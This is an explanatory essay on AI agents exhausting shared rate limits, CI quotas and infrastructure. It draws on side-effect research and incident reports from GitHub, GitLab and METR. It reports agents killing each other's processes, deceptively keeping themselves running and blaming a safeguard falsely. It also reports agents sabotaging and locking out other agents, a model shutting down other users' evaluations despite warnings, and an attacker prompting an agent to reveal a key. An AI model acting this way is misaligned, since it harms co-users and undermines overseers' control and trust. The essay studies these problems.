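If the agent faced a price that included the delay it imposes on others, it wouldn't need to know anything about them. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) calculates a congestion price for sending jobs to each of several models, with a separate term for the extra delay that a job imposes on others. Once these prices are fixed, the cheapest route can be chosen separately for each type of job, and the choices will be compatible. But an ordinary rate limit sets no such price. Zhu notes that providers ration access to discounted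 batch work through rate limits and queues, while the price stays the same whether the machines are busy or idle.

Monthly quotas make the shadow price harder to see. If a team will run out of CI minutes on the 25th, each minute used on the 2nd leaves one fewer for the 25th, but an agent that checks the balance on the 2nd sees thousands of unused minutes. The agent can avoid the harm by waiting for a quiet period if the limit refills each minute, but under a monthly quota, delaying the work helps only if it moves past the reset.

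Cutting an agent's bill can increase the load on a shared limit. In an example by Sanabria, a provider switches from a strong model to a weaker one that answers in 60 milliseconds instead of 100 and draws half the power. The weaker model fails 60% of the time, and users retry after 80% of failures, so an average task takes 1.92 attempts. The provider uses 42% less electricity per task but 15% more machine time. Similarly, an agent's owner who chooses a cheaper model that needs more attempts may lower the bill while increasing the number of requests.

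### Training environments have no colleagues in them

An agent could in principle learn to leave capacity for others even if its designers never specified a value for *V*. The training environment would need to include other users whose failures lowered the agent's reward. Published descriptions of agent training mostly show isolated environments and rewards based on the agent's own results.

*LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, starts every attempt in a fresh sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and scores the final state of the code by running checks. It packages the files the tests need so that the result doesn't depend on outside network services. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) runs 128 isolated environments in parallel for each training update and calculates the reward by fixed rules. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes disposable environments built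 from self-contained task packages, and *ProRL Agent* (2026) also isolates its tasks and scores the output of each.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of training at DeepSeek, a large developer that builds an isolated environment for each attempt and calculates the reward from signals such as exit codes and the share of tests passed. One unit of the platform serves about 3 million environments a day, with more than 380,000 running at once.

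Isolation makes the reward more accurate. If one attempt could use up the capacity of a package server that another attempt needed, the second would fail regardless of what the agent did, and training would discourage those actions. Huang and colleagues warn that failures of shared services can corrupt the reward in this way, so DeepSeek runs several copies of each service. The better these precautions work, the less often an agent in training encounters a shared service that has run out.

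The agents share physical machines, and some have damaged them. One agent ran a command that prints text endlessly, and the platform recorded tens of gigabytes of output. Another searched the whole file system and crashed the operating system's kernel. If such an accident made another agent's attempt on the same machine fail, that agent would presumably receive the low reward, and the agent responsible would learn nothing from the harm.

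*Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) reports that training jobs at Amazon request thousands of environments in bursts that can overwhelm the services of a shared cluster. The platform spaces out the requests, which protects the cluster's other users, but the agent being trained doesn't send those requests or learn to pace them.

These sources mainly describe coding and other computer tasks. It is an inference that developers who publish less about their training also leave the loss to others out of the task reward, and a further inference that this omission changes how agents behave at work. Models also learn from human writing, including plenty of advice about respecting rate limits, and from training on instructions and written principles. An agent may therefore leave room for others even though its task reward gives it no reason to.

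### Exhausting a limit as a side effect

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described this type of problem before language-model agents existed. In one of its examples, a robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on the box. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else in the room that the robot might damage. An objective that covers only one aspect of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand", such as the 2.9 minutes gained in the example of the 900 requests.

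Amodei and colleagues add that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. Under a shared limit, an agent's first 70 requests a minute change the environment a great deal but harm nobody, while the next 20 do all the damage. A penalty for change in general would discourage the harmless requests as well as the harmful ones.

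Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, separate side effects that stop the agent from finishing its task from those that don't. Designers find the second kind harder to identify in advance, and a colleague's refused request is usually of that kind. They describe one method in which the agent puts its task first but accepts a limited loss of performance to reduce side effects. If the agent in the example is allowed to take 10% longer, it finishes in 11 minutes and still causes 130 refusals. It must be allowed to take about 29% longer to cause none.

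Several agents can also cause harm together that none would cause alone. If three agents each make 30 requests a minute alongside the ten colleagues, total demand is 120 and the service refuses 20. With only one of the agents, 40 requests a minute would go unused. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) studies a formal version of this problem. Each agent's task reward depends only on its own situation and actions, but the side effects come from what the agents do together. A separate supervising program has to supply the penalty for these side effects, because the task rewards contain no information about them.

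### Why a quota that refills looks reversible

One general remedy is to reward the agent for being able to return to its starting state. An agent with this reward avoids breaking a vase, because it can't put the vase back together. But the reward stops helping when the task requires an irreversible action. An agent making an omelette loses the whole reward when it breaks the first egg, so the reward no longer discourages it from setting the kitchen on fire.

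Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, propose a broader reward for keeping many possible future tasks achievable. In simplified form, the agent receives an additional reward

*r* = *β* Σ *F*(*i*) × *γ*^*N*ᵢ

where *F*(*i*) is the probability that future task *i* comes next, *N*ᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from the present state, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant results count for less. *β* sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. The reward for reversibility is the special case with a single future task, which is to return to the start.

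Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds. With the reversibility reward, the agent avoided a vase but still pushed a box into a corner and could never get it back out. The future-task reward prevented both side effects when the program could calculate it exactly. An approximate version, which can handle larger problems, still caused between 0.12 and 1.04 side effects per episode, depending on the environment.

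Suppose the agent exhausts a rate limit for ten minutes, and a colleague misses the day's only opportunity to deploy a new version. A minute after the agent stops, the full limit is available again. The agent can return the request counter to its starting state and carry out any later task that needs requests. Both methods therefore assign almost no penalty, although the colleague can no longer deploy on time.

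Discounting gives the agent somewhat more reason to conserve a monthly quota. If each step is a day and *γ* is 0.99, a task that must wait 20 days for the quota to return falls to 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, of its original value. This penalty reflects only the agent's own wait, so it would be the same whether colleagues needed the quota every day or not at all.

The formula could include the missed deployment if the description of the environment did. Releasing the new version on time would then be a possible goal that the agent had made unreachable. Amodei et al. had warned that such penalties depend heavily on how designers represent the environment. For a shared limit, a complete representation would have to include the colleagues' plans and deadlines, which the agent usually can't see. The formula also covers only the agent's own tasks after the current one ends, so it leaves out what other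 people need in the meantime. *Be Considerate* (2021) criticises earlier side-effect methods for considering only the agent's own future abilities and proposes a reward that includes the welfare of others.

Rewarding an agent for preserving its own future options can also give it a reason to interfere with the people it shares resources with. In one of the grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. The agent with the basic future-task reward took the sushi off the belt, because once it was eaten, no future task could involve it. An agent with the same reward and a shared CI quota would have a reason to cancel its colleagues' jobs to save the minutes for its own future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive by comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The agent then gets no credit for preserving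 options that would have disappeared anyway, and in the exact version of the method it left the sushi alone.

### Is a limit permission to use all of it?

Blaming the agent may seem unfair. The organisation accepted a limit of 100 requests a minute and gave the agent a credential that can use all of them, so an agent that makes 90 has broken no rule. Unused requests are also wasted once the rate limiter's bucket is full, so an agent that always held back would finish later without helping anyone when its colleagues were away. If the organisation wanted to reserve capacity for people, it could have set a lower limit for the agent.

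A cap on the total doesn't determine how the users should divide it. A limit of 100 requests a minute allows the agent 90 and its ten colleagues 10 between them, but it equally allows 70 and 30. The limit can't give each of the eleven users permission to take everything, because together they would then have permission to make 1,100 requests a minute. Pooling works because people rarely need their maximum at the same moment. An agent that runs near the limit for long periods undermines that assumption, even if it follows every rule.

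The objection is right that taking most of a limit can be justified. If the agent is repairing a payment system that is down, saving a minute may well be worth more than 70 routine requests, and the fast run is then better for the group too. But this depends on the value of the repair compared with the colleagues' work, and neither the limit nor the task reward reflects that comparison. The objection is stronger still if an administrator has given the agent a separate allowance of 70 requests a minute and reserved the other 30 for people. The administrator has then already decided how to divide the capacity, and the agent can use its whole share without taking anything from its colleagues.

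## What has happened in deployed systems?

On 31 March 2026, many customers of GitLab, a code-hosting company, got rate-limit errors when they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 models. GitLab buys access to these models and offers them through its coding assistant and agents, so its customers all draw on GitLab's quota with Anthropic.

GitLab's *Elevated count of Claude Opus 4.6 rate limit exceeded errors* (2026) traces the errors to a single outside internet address. Whoever controlled it used automated trial accounts to send over 68% of the requests to a proxy in GitLab's agent platform that forwards requests to a model and returns the answers. GitLab doesn't say what share of the whole quota the address consumed, how long the errors lasted or how many customers they affected. Customers who knew to switch to a different model could keep working.

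GitLab describes the traffic as abuse, and someone presumably set up the accounts to use expensive models for free. Agents may have sent some of the requests, but nothing in GitLab's description suggests that an agent decided to create the accounts.

The problem was harder to see because GitLab's monitoring didn't add together the use of two services that shared an Anthropic quota. Each could have looked normal while the total reached the limit. Settings for the two models were also missing, which left some use untracked. GitLab blocked the address, which stopped more than 15,000 events. Error rates improved, though other addresses continued to send unusual amounts of traffic. GitLab also asked Anthropic for a larger quota and began work on the monitoring and on trial-account abuse.

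### The GitHub outage of 17 August 2026

GitHub's outage on 17 August affected far more people, and no single user caused it. It lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes and disrupted the website, logins, CI jobs, the API and Copilot, according to *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) by GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov. It was an overload of GitHub's own systems, not the exhaustion of any customer's limit.

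Pingoru's *GitHub Outage History* (2026) reproduces GitHub's technical analysis of an outage. Traffic reached a new peak at a data centre in the central United States, and a helper program that handles network traffic for one of GitHub's services reached its cap on simultaneous requests. GitHub's systems did not start more copies of the helper because the scaling policy monitored only the service, not the helper. The failure spread until four load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among servers, also reached their limits. Many services check logins through the same route, so they began to fail too. At the peak, about 20% of web and API requests failed, as did about half of the downloads of raw files and code archives.

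Two kinds of retries then added to the load, and Hochstein (2026) notes in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* that they were independent. GitHub's own gateway retried failed requests and overloaded internal load balancers. A bug in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, could also make it send many extra requests whenever it failed to get a credential for Copilot. The Copilot Token Service, which issues these credentials, normally receives 7,000 to 9,000 requests a second but received 70,000 to 100,000 during the outage. If the number of developers who needed a credential stayed about the same, roughly nine in ten of those requests were repeats.

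As Hochstein notes, GitHub couldn't repair the editor on every developer's computer during an outage, so its engineers had to stop the retries on the server side. They reduced the gateway's retries, blocked requests to the credential service and then let traffic return gradually. Most GitHub services had recovered by 16:36 UTC, about three hours after the outage began. The credential service took nearly four and a half hours longer to recover. GitHub adds that attacks by scrapers, programs that download material in bulk, also slowed the recovery.

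GitHub's automated monitoring detected the errors, and the company opened a public incident 12 minutes after they began. Engineers took much longer to find the cause and were still looking for it nearly three hours into the outage, according to GitHub's status page.

Fedorov writes that no code or configuration change caused the outage, while the technical analysis attributes it to a misconfigured scaling policy. Both statements can be true if the faulty policy was already in place and did no harm until traffic reached the new peak.

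The editor's retry loop resembles the retry storms described earlier, but fixed code, not a language model, repeated the requests. People who used Copilot's agents through the affected software were among those who lost access.

### How much of GitHub's growth comes from agents?

Fedorov reports that monthly commits (saved changes to code) grew from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August, and says this growth explains the pressure on GitHub's systems. He doesn't mention AI as the cause, but Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* says the increase fits the growing amount of code AI produces.

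In April, GitHub (2026) said that its growth came mainly from a sharp increase in work by agents since December 2025. The company had started a plan in October to increase capacity tenfold, but by February it had decided to design for thirty times its current scale. In its report for May, GitHub (2026) again attributed rapid traffic growth "in large part" to AI-assisted and agentic work. However, in its accounts of 17 August, GitHub doesn't say that agents caused that day's peak or what share of the traffic they sent.

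The growth continued after the outage. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) reports 7.38 billion commits in September, more than five times the number a year earlier. GitHub's CI service, Actions, ran 3.26 billion times that month, more than four times as often as a year earlier.

GitHub's annual figures allow a rough estimate of the agents' share. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese summary of them, reports that agents drafted the first version of over 40% of pull requests (proposed code changes) in September, up from 17% in March. Agents drafted 110 million in September, about six times the March number. These figures imply totals of roughly 108 million pull requests in March and at most 275 million in September. Agents therefore started about 92 million of the at most 167 million added, or at least about 55%.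 That supports GitHub's description of agents as the main driver, but other work may also have grown substantially. Pull requests are only one source of load, and a person may have asked for each of the agents' drafts.

A single pull request on GitHub can involve code storage, permission checks, search, notifications, CI and several databases. Kumari reports that one push can make CI and code-scanning systems read data thousands of times. An agent can therefore stay within every limit GitHub sets for its user and still add load to components that all customers share. When millions of agents do this, nobody can attribute an outage to any one of them.

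Two other incidents in August show how little spare capacity GitHub had. GitHub (2026) describes an Actions outage of nearly 11 hours on 6 August. A routine software update briefly reduced the capacity of services that were already close to their limits. During the recovery, a bug gave cancelled jobs to the CI machines, which got stuck retrying them while valid jobs waited.

On 26 August, a burst of events arrived during a daily peak and overloaded a database that GitHub Actions depends on. For nearly three hours, runs started late or failed. GitHub said its shared infrastructure had not kept up with the growth of Actions. It had no automatic way to slow incoming work when the database was under stress, so engineers had to adjust the limits by hand. Copilot's code reviews, which run on Actions, were also affected.

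Growth in traffic hasn't produced a steady rise in outages, however. Oleksy's monthly *GitHub availability report* (2026) lists five incidents that degraded service in August, two in September and eight in October. Pingoru, which counts many more incidents than GitHub does, recorded 27 in April and 25 in October, and the time with at least one incident open fell from 135 hours to 54. Over the same period, GitHub added much more computing capacity and moved more of its traffic to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

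### When Copilot's own limits ran out

In several smaller incidents, a rate limit inside GitHub blocked requests. The largest for which GitHub gives a user count began on 9 February 2026, when a surge of traffic to Copilot's coding agent exceeded an internal limit. According to GitHub's *Degraded performance for Copilot Coding Agent* (2026), 154,000 users saw failed requests over about six hours. GitHub doesn't say what caused the surge. It ended the incident by raising the limit, which suggests that the systems behind the limit could handle more traffic than it allowed.

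Users received a 500 error, the standard response for a server fault, instead of a 429, the standard response for too many requests. Someone who sees a 500 error has no reason to suspect that a limit has been reached, and a program that slows down only after a 429 would not slow down.

GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026) reports that the initial deployment of Claude Opus 4.6 in Copilot caused no problems, but a surge in traffic from Europe the next day exceeded the limit GitHub had set for the model. Over 86 minutes, about half of the people using the model in VS Code had agent steps fail. GitHub had prepared a message to warn users about high demand, but a configuration error stopped it from appearing.

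As far as GitHub's accounts show, these two cases happened only because many people used agents at once and the limit was too low for their combined use. A limiter can also refuse requests when nobody has used too much, as on 9 April, when a bug delayed most new agent sessions (GitHub, 2026).

### Ordinary software exhausts shared limits too

Conventional programs have caused similar problems. On 17 November 2025, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the packages a project depends on, exceeded the rate limit of GitHub's container registry, a store of packaged software. GitHub (2025) reports that, for more than two hours, about 57% of Dependabot's jobs missed their target time. GitHub reduced the rate at which Dependabot started jobs and raised the registry's limit.

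On 5 May 2026, GitHub was starting additional virtual machines for CI in one region. Each new machine had to fetch a copy of its software from storage, and the requests exceeded an internal rate limit. GitHub's software had logic to back off when rate-limited, but the storage system returned a code that didn't trigger it. About 13.5% of jobs that requested a standard machine failed, and 8,500 Copilot code review requests timed out, although the people who made them hadn't caused the limit to be exceeded.

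Two weeks later, a newly enabled feature increased calls to a component that several Copilot services shared. GitHub reports that the component's rate limits then ran out. At the worst point, about 13% of Copilot API requests failed, along with 24% of attempts to start remote sessions. Engineers reduced the API error rate to about 0.3% within three hours, but took more than six additional hours to finish and confirm the repair.

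An incident on 23 October comes closer to what a swarm of subagents might do. When GitHub publishes a security advisory, a program creates events for the repositories that the advisory may affect. That day, these events filled the queue for Dependabot's security alerts and delayed events from developers' pushes, so developers who had fixed a vulnerability still saw the alert for it. The incident remained open for nearly four hours. GitHub then moved the program's work so that it wouldn't delay other events, and limited it to a fixed rate.

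In all four cases, GitHub's engineers controlled both the program that made the requests and the service that refused them, yet they still hit the limit unexpectedly. An outside developer who gives an agent access to GitHub or a cloud provider knows much less about the limits. It is therefore plausible that agents exhaust limits by accident, without any tendency to take more than their share, and a sudden increase in 429 responses in an office with many agents isn't enough evidence to blame one of them.

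### Why METR missed three weeks of heavy use

People who depend on a shared allowance may not realise that anything unusual has happened when someone uses it up. This happened to METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models. Attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used it over three weeks to spend about $600,000 worth of credits.

METR (2026) attributes the theft and the use of the credits to outside attackers, but agents played a part in how the attackers got the key. A METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine, through an app that AI had largely written. A fault in the app silently turned off its login check, and the machine was open to the public internet for several days. An attacker found the machine and prompted an agent to reveal the key.

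METR gives three reasons why it didn't notice the use sooner. Its staff run large evaluations and often test models before release, so they were used to odd rate-limit and API errors, many of them unrelated to high usage. Only some users of the internal dashboard could see data on rate-limited requests. And the model developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to check, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on that type of key.

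METR eventually realised that the increase didn't come from any evaluation and traced it to the researcher's machine. It has since added spending alerts where possible, started monitoring for unusual use of keys, and reduced false alarms.

METR doesn't report that the theft caused its own researchers to be refused service, so the case is evidence about detection, not starvation. It suggests that an authorised agent would be harder to catch than the attackers were. METR could identify the attackers' use as illegitimate because it wasn't part of any evaluation. If one of METR's own agents had used the same credits during an evaluation, that check would not have caught it.

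### A team that locks itself out

The case that opened this account, in which an agent uses up its own team's limit and a colleague is refused, is much harder to document. Peter Steinberger, founder of the open-source agent system OpenClaw, has complained that his team often runs into GitHub's API limits. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* (2026), a Turkish news report, quotes him as saying that GitHub's system was not designed for agents. He has direct experience of the problem, but the report doesn't say which limit his team reached, how long the refusals lasted or whether the agents' use stopped a person from working.

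Meiklejohn's project nearly exhausted its CI quota. When Phoenix's agents flooded a project with code changes, the project's CI jobs waited for more than half an hour. This was a real loss of access, although the jobs were delayed rather than refused. Phoenix was also at least partly responsible for the decision to let agents make so many changes.

The following table sorts the main cases by cause. The outage of 17 August appears twice because growth in demand started it and retries from client software prolonged it. "Client software" includes GitHub's own programs when they call another GitHub service.

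| Main cause | Case | What ran short | Who or what used it up | Who lost access, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's decision | Phoenix's project, 2026 (partly the owner's decision) | CI machines | Agents making six times the usual number of changes | The project's CI jobs; waits of more than half an hour |
| Client software | GitHub, 17 November 2025 | Rate limit of the container registry | Dependabot | Dependabot's own jobs, 57% of them late; over 2 hours |
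| Client software | GitHub, 5 May 2026 | Internal storage rate limit | Software that starts CI machines | CI and code review users; under 4 hours |
| Client software | GitHub, 19 May 2026 | Rate limits of a shared component | A newly enabled feature | Copilot users; over 9 hours, with few errors after the first 3 |
| Client software | GitHub, 17 August 2026, later stage | Capacity of the Copilot Token Service | Retries from VS Code | Copilot users in some applications; until 21:02 UTC |
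| Client software | GitHub, 23 October 2026 | Queue for security alerts | A program that handles new advisories | Developers waiting for alerts to close; nearly 4 hours |
| Human abuse | GitLab, 31 March 2026 | GitLab's Anthropic quota | Automated trial accounts at one address | Users of GitLab's agents and proxy; duration not given |
| Human abuse | METR, March 2026 | Free model credits | Attackers with a stolen key | No refusals reported; three weeks of use |
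| Growth in demand | GitHub, 9 February 2026 | Internal rate limit for the coding agent | A traffic surge of unstated origin | 154,000 users; about 6 hours |
| Growth in demand | GitHub, 10 February 2026 | Rate limit for Claude Opus 4.6 | Copilot users as a group | About half of that model's VS Code users; 86 minutes |
| Growth in demand | GitHub, 17 August 2026, first stage | Network capacity at one data centre | GitHub's traffic as a whole | Users of most services; about 3 hours |
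| Growth in demand | GitHub, 26 August 2026 | Capacity of a shared database | Events that trigger CI jobs | Actions users; nearly 3 hours |

None of the companies in the table blames an agent's decision for its incident. This partly reflects which incidents become public. GitHub and GitLab have customers who want to know why a service failed and staff who investigate, but a team of six whose deployments stop on the 25th of the month has no such audience. GitLab rated its incident only severity 3, on a scale where 1 is the most serious, even though paying customers were refused. A small team would probably not open an incident at all.

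Most refusals also end before anyone has a reason to investigate. A developer who gets a 429 response can work on something else until the limit resets, and by then requests work again. Anyone who did investigate would know whose request failed, but would need usage records for every credential to find out who made the thousands of requests before it. If an agent and its owner used the same credential, the investigator would still have to tell their requests apart.

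The agent's owner is unlikely to raise the matter either. The owner may never hear about the refusal, and a team that stays within a prepaid allowance gets no unusual bill to investigate.

Everyday cases are probably under-reported, because teams would most likely settle them in a chat channel and never publish an account. They may still be uncommon. Many teams have far more capacity than they use, or pay for extra when they run out. Someone who can't deploy for a whole afternoon will also usually complain, and a colleague may then find the agent and stop it.

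## How do agents behave when they compete for a limit, and do safety tests measure it?

Unlike the companies in the incidents above, Anthropic has described a case in which its agents acted against each other. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company set copies of the model to work on mathematics problems. The program that launched them sometimes accidentally put several in the same working directory, where they shared files, utilities and API rate limits. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and its general-use version, Claude Fable 5, many of the agents killed the processes of agents sharing their resources and tried to keep their own alive, partly through deception. Some wrongly blamed an automatic safeguard for the interruptions.

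The case is better evidence about shared workspaces than about shared limits, because Anthropic doesn't report that the rate limit ran out or that any agent killed another to get more requests. Agents that edit the same files can ruin each other's work even when there is plenty of capacity. Some agents in this case wrote scripts to kill duplicate processes, so they may have taken the others for leftover copies of their own job. A person who finds the same program running twice will often stop one copy too, but would normally ask around if it restarted.

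Anthropic calls such conflicts very rare and observed one instance. It gives no percentage, but ranks them as rarer than cases where the model worked around restrictions, which made up less than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored.

That rate depends heavily on how often agents share a workspace. If they did so in 1 of every 50,000 responses and fought every time, the overall rate would be only 0.002%, but anyone putting ten agents in one directory should still expect a fight. A single instance can't establish how often agents fight once they share a workspace, but many of the agents took part, so one faulty copy can't explain the fight.

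### Thirty requests a second

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a later experiment that comes closer to a shared rate limit. Researchers asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. Agents that had no other way to coordinate started background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A single program polling GitHub 30 times a second would use up a developer's 5,000 hourly requests in less than three minutes.

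An agent might do this for the same reason that frequent retries help on a crowded limit. If the queue picks requests at random, an agent that sends more requests gets more jobs. Suppose ten agents each send 100 requests a minute, so each gets a tenth of the jobs. If one of them doubles its rate, its share rises to 200/1,100, or about 18%, and each of the others' shares falls to about 9%. If the other nine then double their rates, each agent is back to a tenth and the system has twice as many requests to handle.

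The race stops only when requests cost the sender something. If the queue accepts *C* jobs a minute, a job is worth *v* to an agent and each request costs it *c*, then *n* identical agents that each look after their own interest will settle at

*q* = *C* × *v* × (*n* − 1) / (*n*² × *c*)

requests a minute each. Ten agents would together spend 90% of the value of all the jobs on trying to get them. When a language model makes each request itself, *c* includes the price of a model call. A background program that polls on its own makes *c* almost zero, and the formula then gives an enormous number of requests.

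Anthropic doesn't say how its queue chose among requests, how many agents took part in that run or how many jobs the system could have accepted. The system may have had room for only 117 jobs, in which case the flood wasted effort without reducing the total, or the flood may have slowed the system down so that it accepted fewer jobs than it could have. Anthropic also doesn't say how the agents divided the 117 jobs, so it's unclear whether one agent got most of them and the others were starved, or each got a similar number and merely had to wait.

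The researchers blame the flooding partly on the tendency of a model's copies to make the same choice. In another of their experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Copies that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner but both lose if both do it, all betrayed each other at the same moment. Ten copies of an agent that share a rate limit are more likely than ten developers to check their test runs at the same interval and respond to a refusal in the same way. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, because they will have different instructions and histories and may run on different models.

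Agents running on some newer models avoid conflicts over shared files by rarely editing the same ones. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game for 12 hours. The groups of 80 on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few, often because the changes conflicted. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but each worked mostly in its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents both shared files and merged most of their work.

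Agents that keep apart in this way still draw on the same rate limit, even if they never touch the same file. Researchers can easily miss this load in a test. In the game experiment, the agents used a self-hosted repository, and the researchers measured merged changes and shared code. At the 60 CI minutes per push in the earlier example, 980 pull requests would use at least 58,800 minutes, nearly twenty times the monthly allowance on GitHub's Team plan.

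### Three agents and one server

Anthropic also staged a conflict after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Researchers asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a separate machine, but gave each copy a different target language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. The researchers ran the test 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

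With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them deliberately and began to sabotage each other. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked the others out or the conflict didn't end. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which the agents typically explained their instructions to each other, removed their sabotage and asked a person to decide.

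The 98% describes only how the runs ended, so it is consistent with the fight among the Mythos 5 agents in June. In some runs, an agent locked the others out and later reversed it. A truce after an hour's lockout counts the same as one reached in the first minute, even though the lockout would disrupt anyone who needed the server during that hour. Anthropic adds that its most capable models were not simply better at handling these conflicts, because they could also take forceful action faster.

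The conflict was harder to resolve than most conflicts over a limit, because the program could end up in only one language, whereas three agents can split 90 requests a minute into 30 each. But the agents on the server could find out who was interfering with them, and they left each other messages in files and in the notes attached to code changes. An agent whose API request fails because a limit has run out usually can't find out who used it up or leave them a message.

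Agents can settle a conflict peacefully without consulting the people it affects. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers withdrew, abandoning what their users had asked for. The agent working in Rust had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. Agents negotiating shares of a CI quota might likewise agree on a division that no one on the team had approved, and a colleague without an agent would be left out of the negotiation.

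### The evaluation that took the others with it

An agent can also cut off other users without exhausting a shared limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that a researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation. The model shut down similar evaluations for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful.

The other users lost work on shared machines because the agent's command was not limited to the requesting researcher's jobs. A quota on the agent's own usage would not have helped, because the agent used almost no capacity and stopping the evaluations presumably freed machines. Allowing the agent to stop only that researcher's jobs would have protected the other users' work.

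Such a mistake can still cause a shortage afterwards. If ten colleagues each lose an evaluation that had run for six hours on one machine without saving intermediate results, they need sixty machine-hours to redo the work. They will probably all restart at about the same time, and may then compete for machines that were sufficient when their work was spread over the day.

Anthropic lists the shutdown among the most severe incidents from its internal use of the model. It observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and changed the model's training in response. That total includes leaked material and attempts to conceal rule-breaking, so it doesn't measure how often other users lost access. Anthropic admits that its automated tests had not clearly shown how severe the problem could be, because long sessions on networked computers were hard to imitate.

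### Loops and background processes in *Agents of Chaos*

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a setting closer to everyday use. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in six agents that ran on OpenClaw. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of a command shell. The study was designed to show that certain failures can happen, so it gives case histories rather than failure rates.

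One set of tests began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange of messages, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. The researchers later found that a user had prompted the agents every few messages to continue. They then tried four times to produce a real loop, using agents that ran on Kimi K2.5.

In the first attempt, someone other than the owner asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing changed. Ash sensibly lengthened the interval between checks and stopped after about three minutes. In the second attempt, the task required Ash to update and monitor the same file, so each check would create a new change. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. The researcher asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that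 would be hard to stop, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

The third attempt led to a six-minute exchange in which another agent, Flux, mistook its own messages for those of a twin. In the fourth, the researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and always add a question. In the February 2026 version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues report that this conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. *AI Infrastructure Safety*, a web catalogue of agent failures, says the same exchange lasted about an hour and that both agents ended it themselves. The February version says that the owner intervened, so the two accounts also disagree about how well the agents could stop.

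Whichever duration is right, 60,000 tokens is a small amount. Over nine days, it averages fewer than five tokens a minute. An organisation on the lowest standard limit for Claude Fable 5.2 could send that many input tokens in about seven seconds. The conversation matters because nothing in the agents' instructions would have ended it, but it would hardly have affected anyone who shared a limit with them. The background scripts used no model tokens while they ran, so a token count would not include any machine resources they used.

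The researchers caused one real loss of access when one of them sent an agent about ten emails in a row, with attachments of roughly 10 MB each, until the owner confirmed that the email server had stopped working. The agent didn't warn its owner about the storage it was using. However, the server belonged to the owner, and every agent had a separate machine, so an agent that wasted processing time or disk space couldn't deprive another agent of them.

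### Why a fishery is not a rate limit

GovSim, a simulation from 2024, also studies restraint, using shared natural resources. In one version, five language models fish in the same lake. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever the models leave at the end of a month doubles, up to that maximum. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If it takes 60 tons a month instead, the stock falls to 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, and in the third month the models can take everything and end the fishery. The best model tested kept the resource alive for the full twelve months in fewer than 54% of its runs. Much stronger models have since replaced those tested, so that figure is now mainly of historical interest.

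Overfishing reduces what the lake can produce next month, but a rate limit of 100 requests a minute allows 100 in the next minute no matter how many the agents have just sent. The damage from overuse is therefore usually shorter, but the agent also has less reason to hold back. In the fishery, a purely selfish model that plans ahead will leave fish in the lake because it can catch their offspring later. An agent that leaves requests unused gains nothing from them once the minute is over, so its restraint benefits only other people.

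A model could therefore become very good at the fishing game just by planning further ahead, and still flood a job queue. This makes Anthropic's August 2026 experiment more relevant to API limits, although its published results are much less detailed.

A monthly quota falls between the two. An agent that expects to need CI minutes later in the month has a selfish reason to save them. But saved minutes don't multiply, and the full quota returns at the reset even if the team has used it all.

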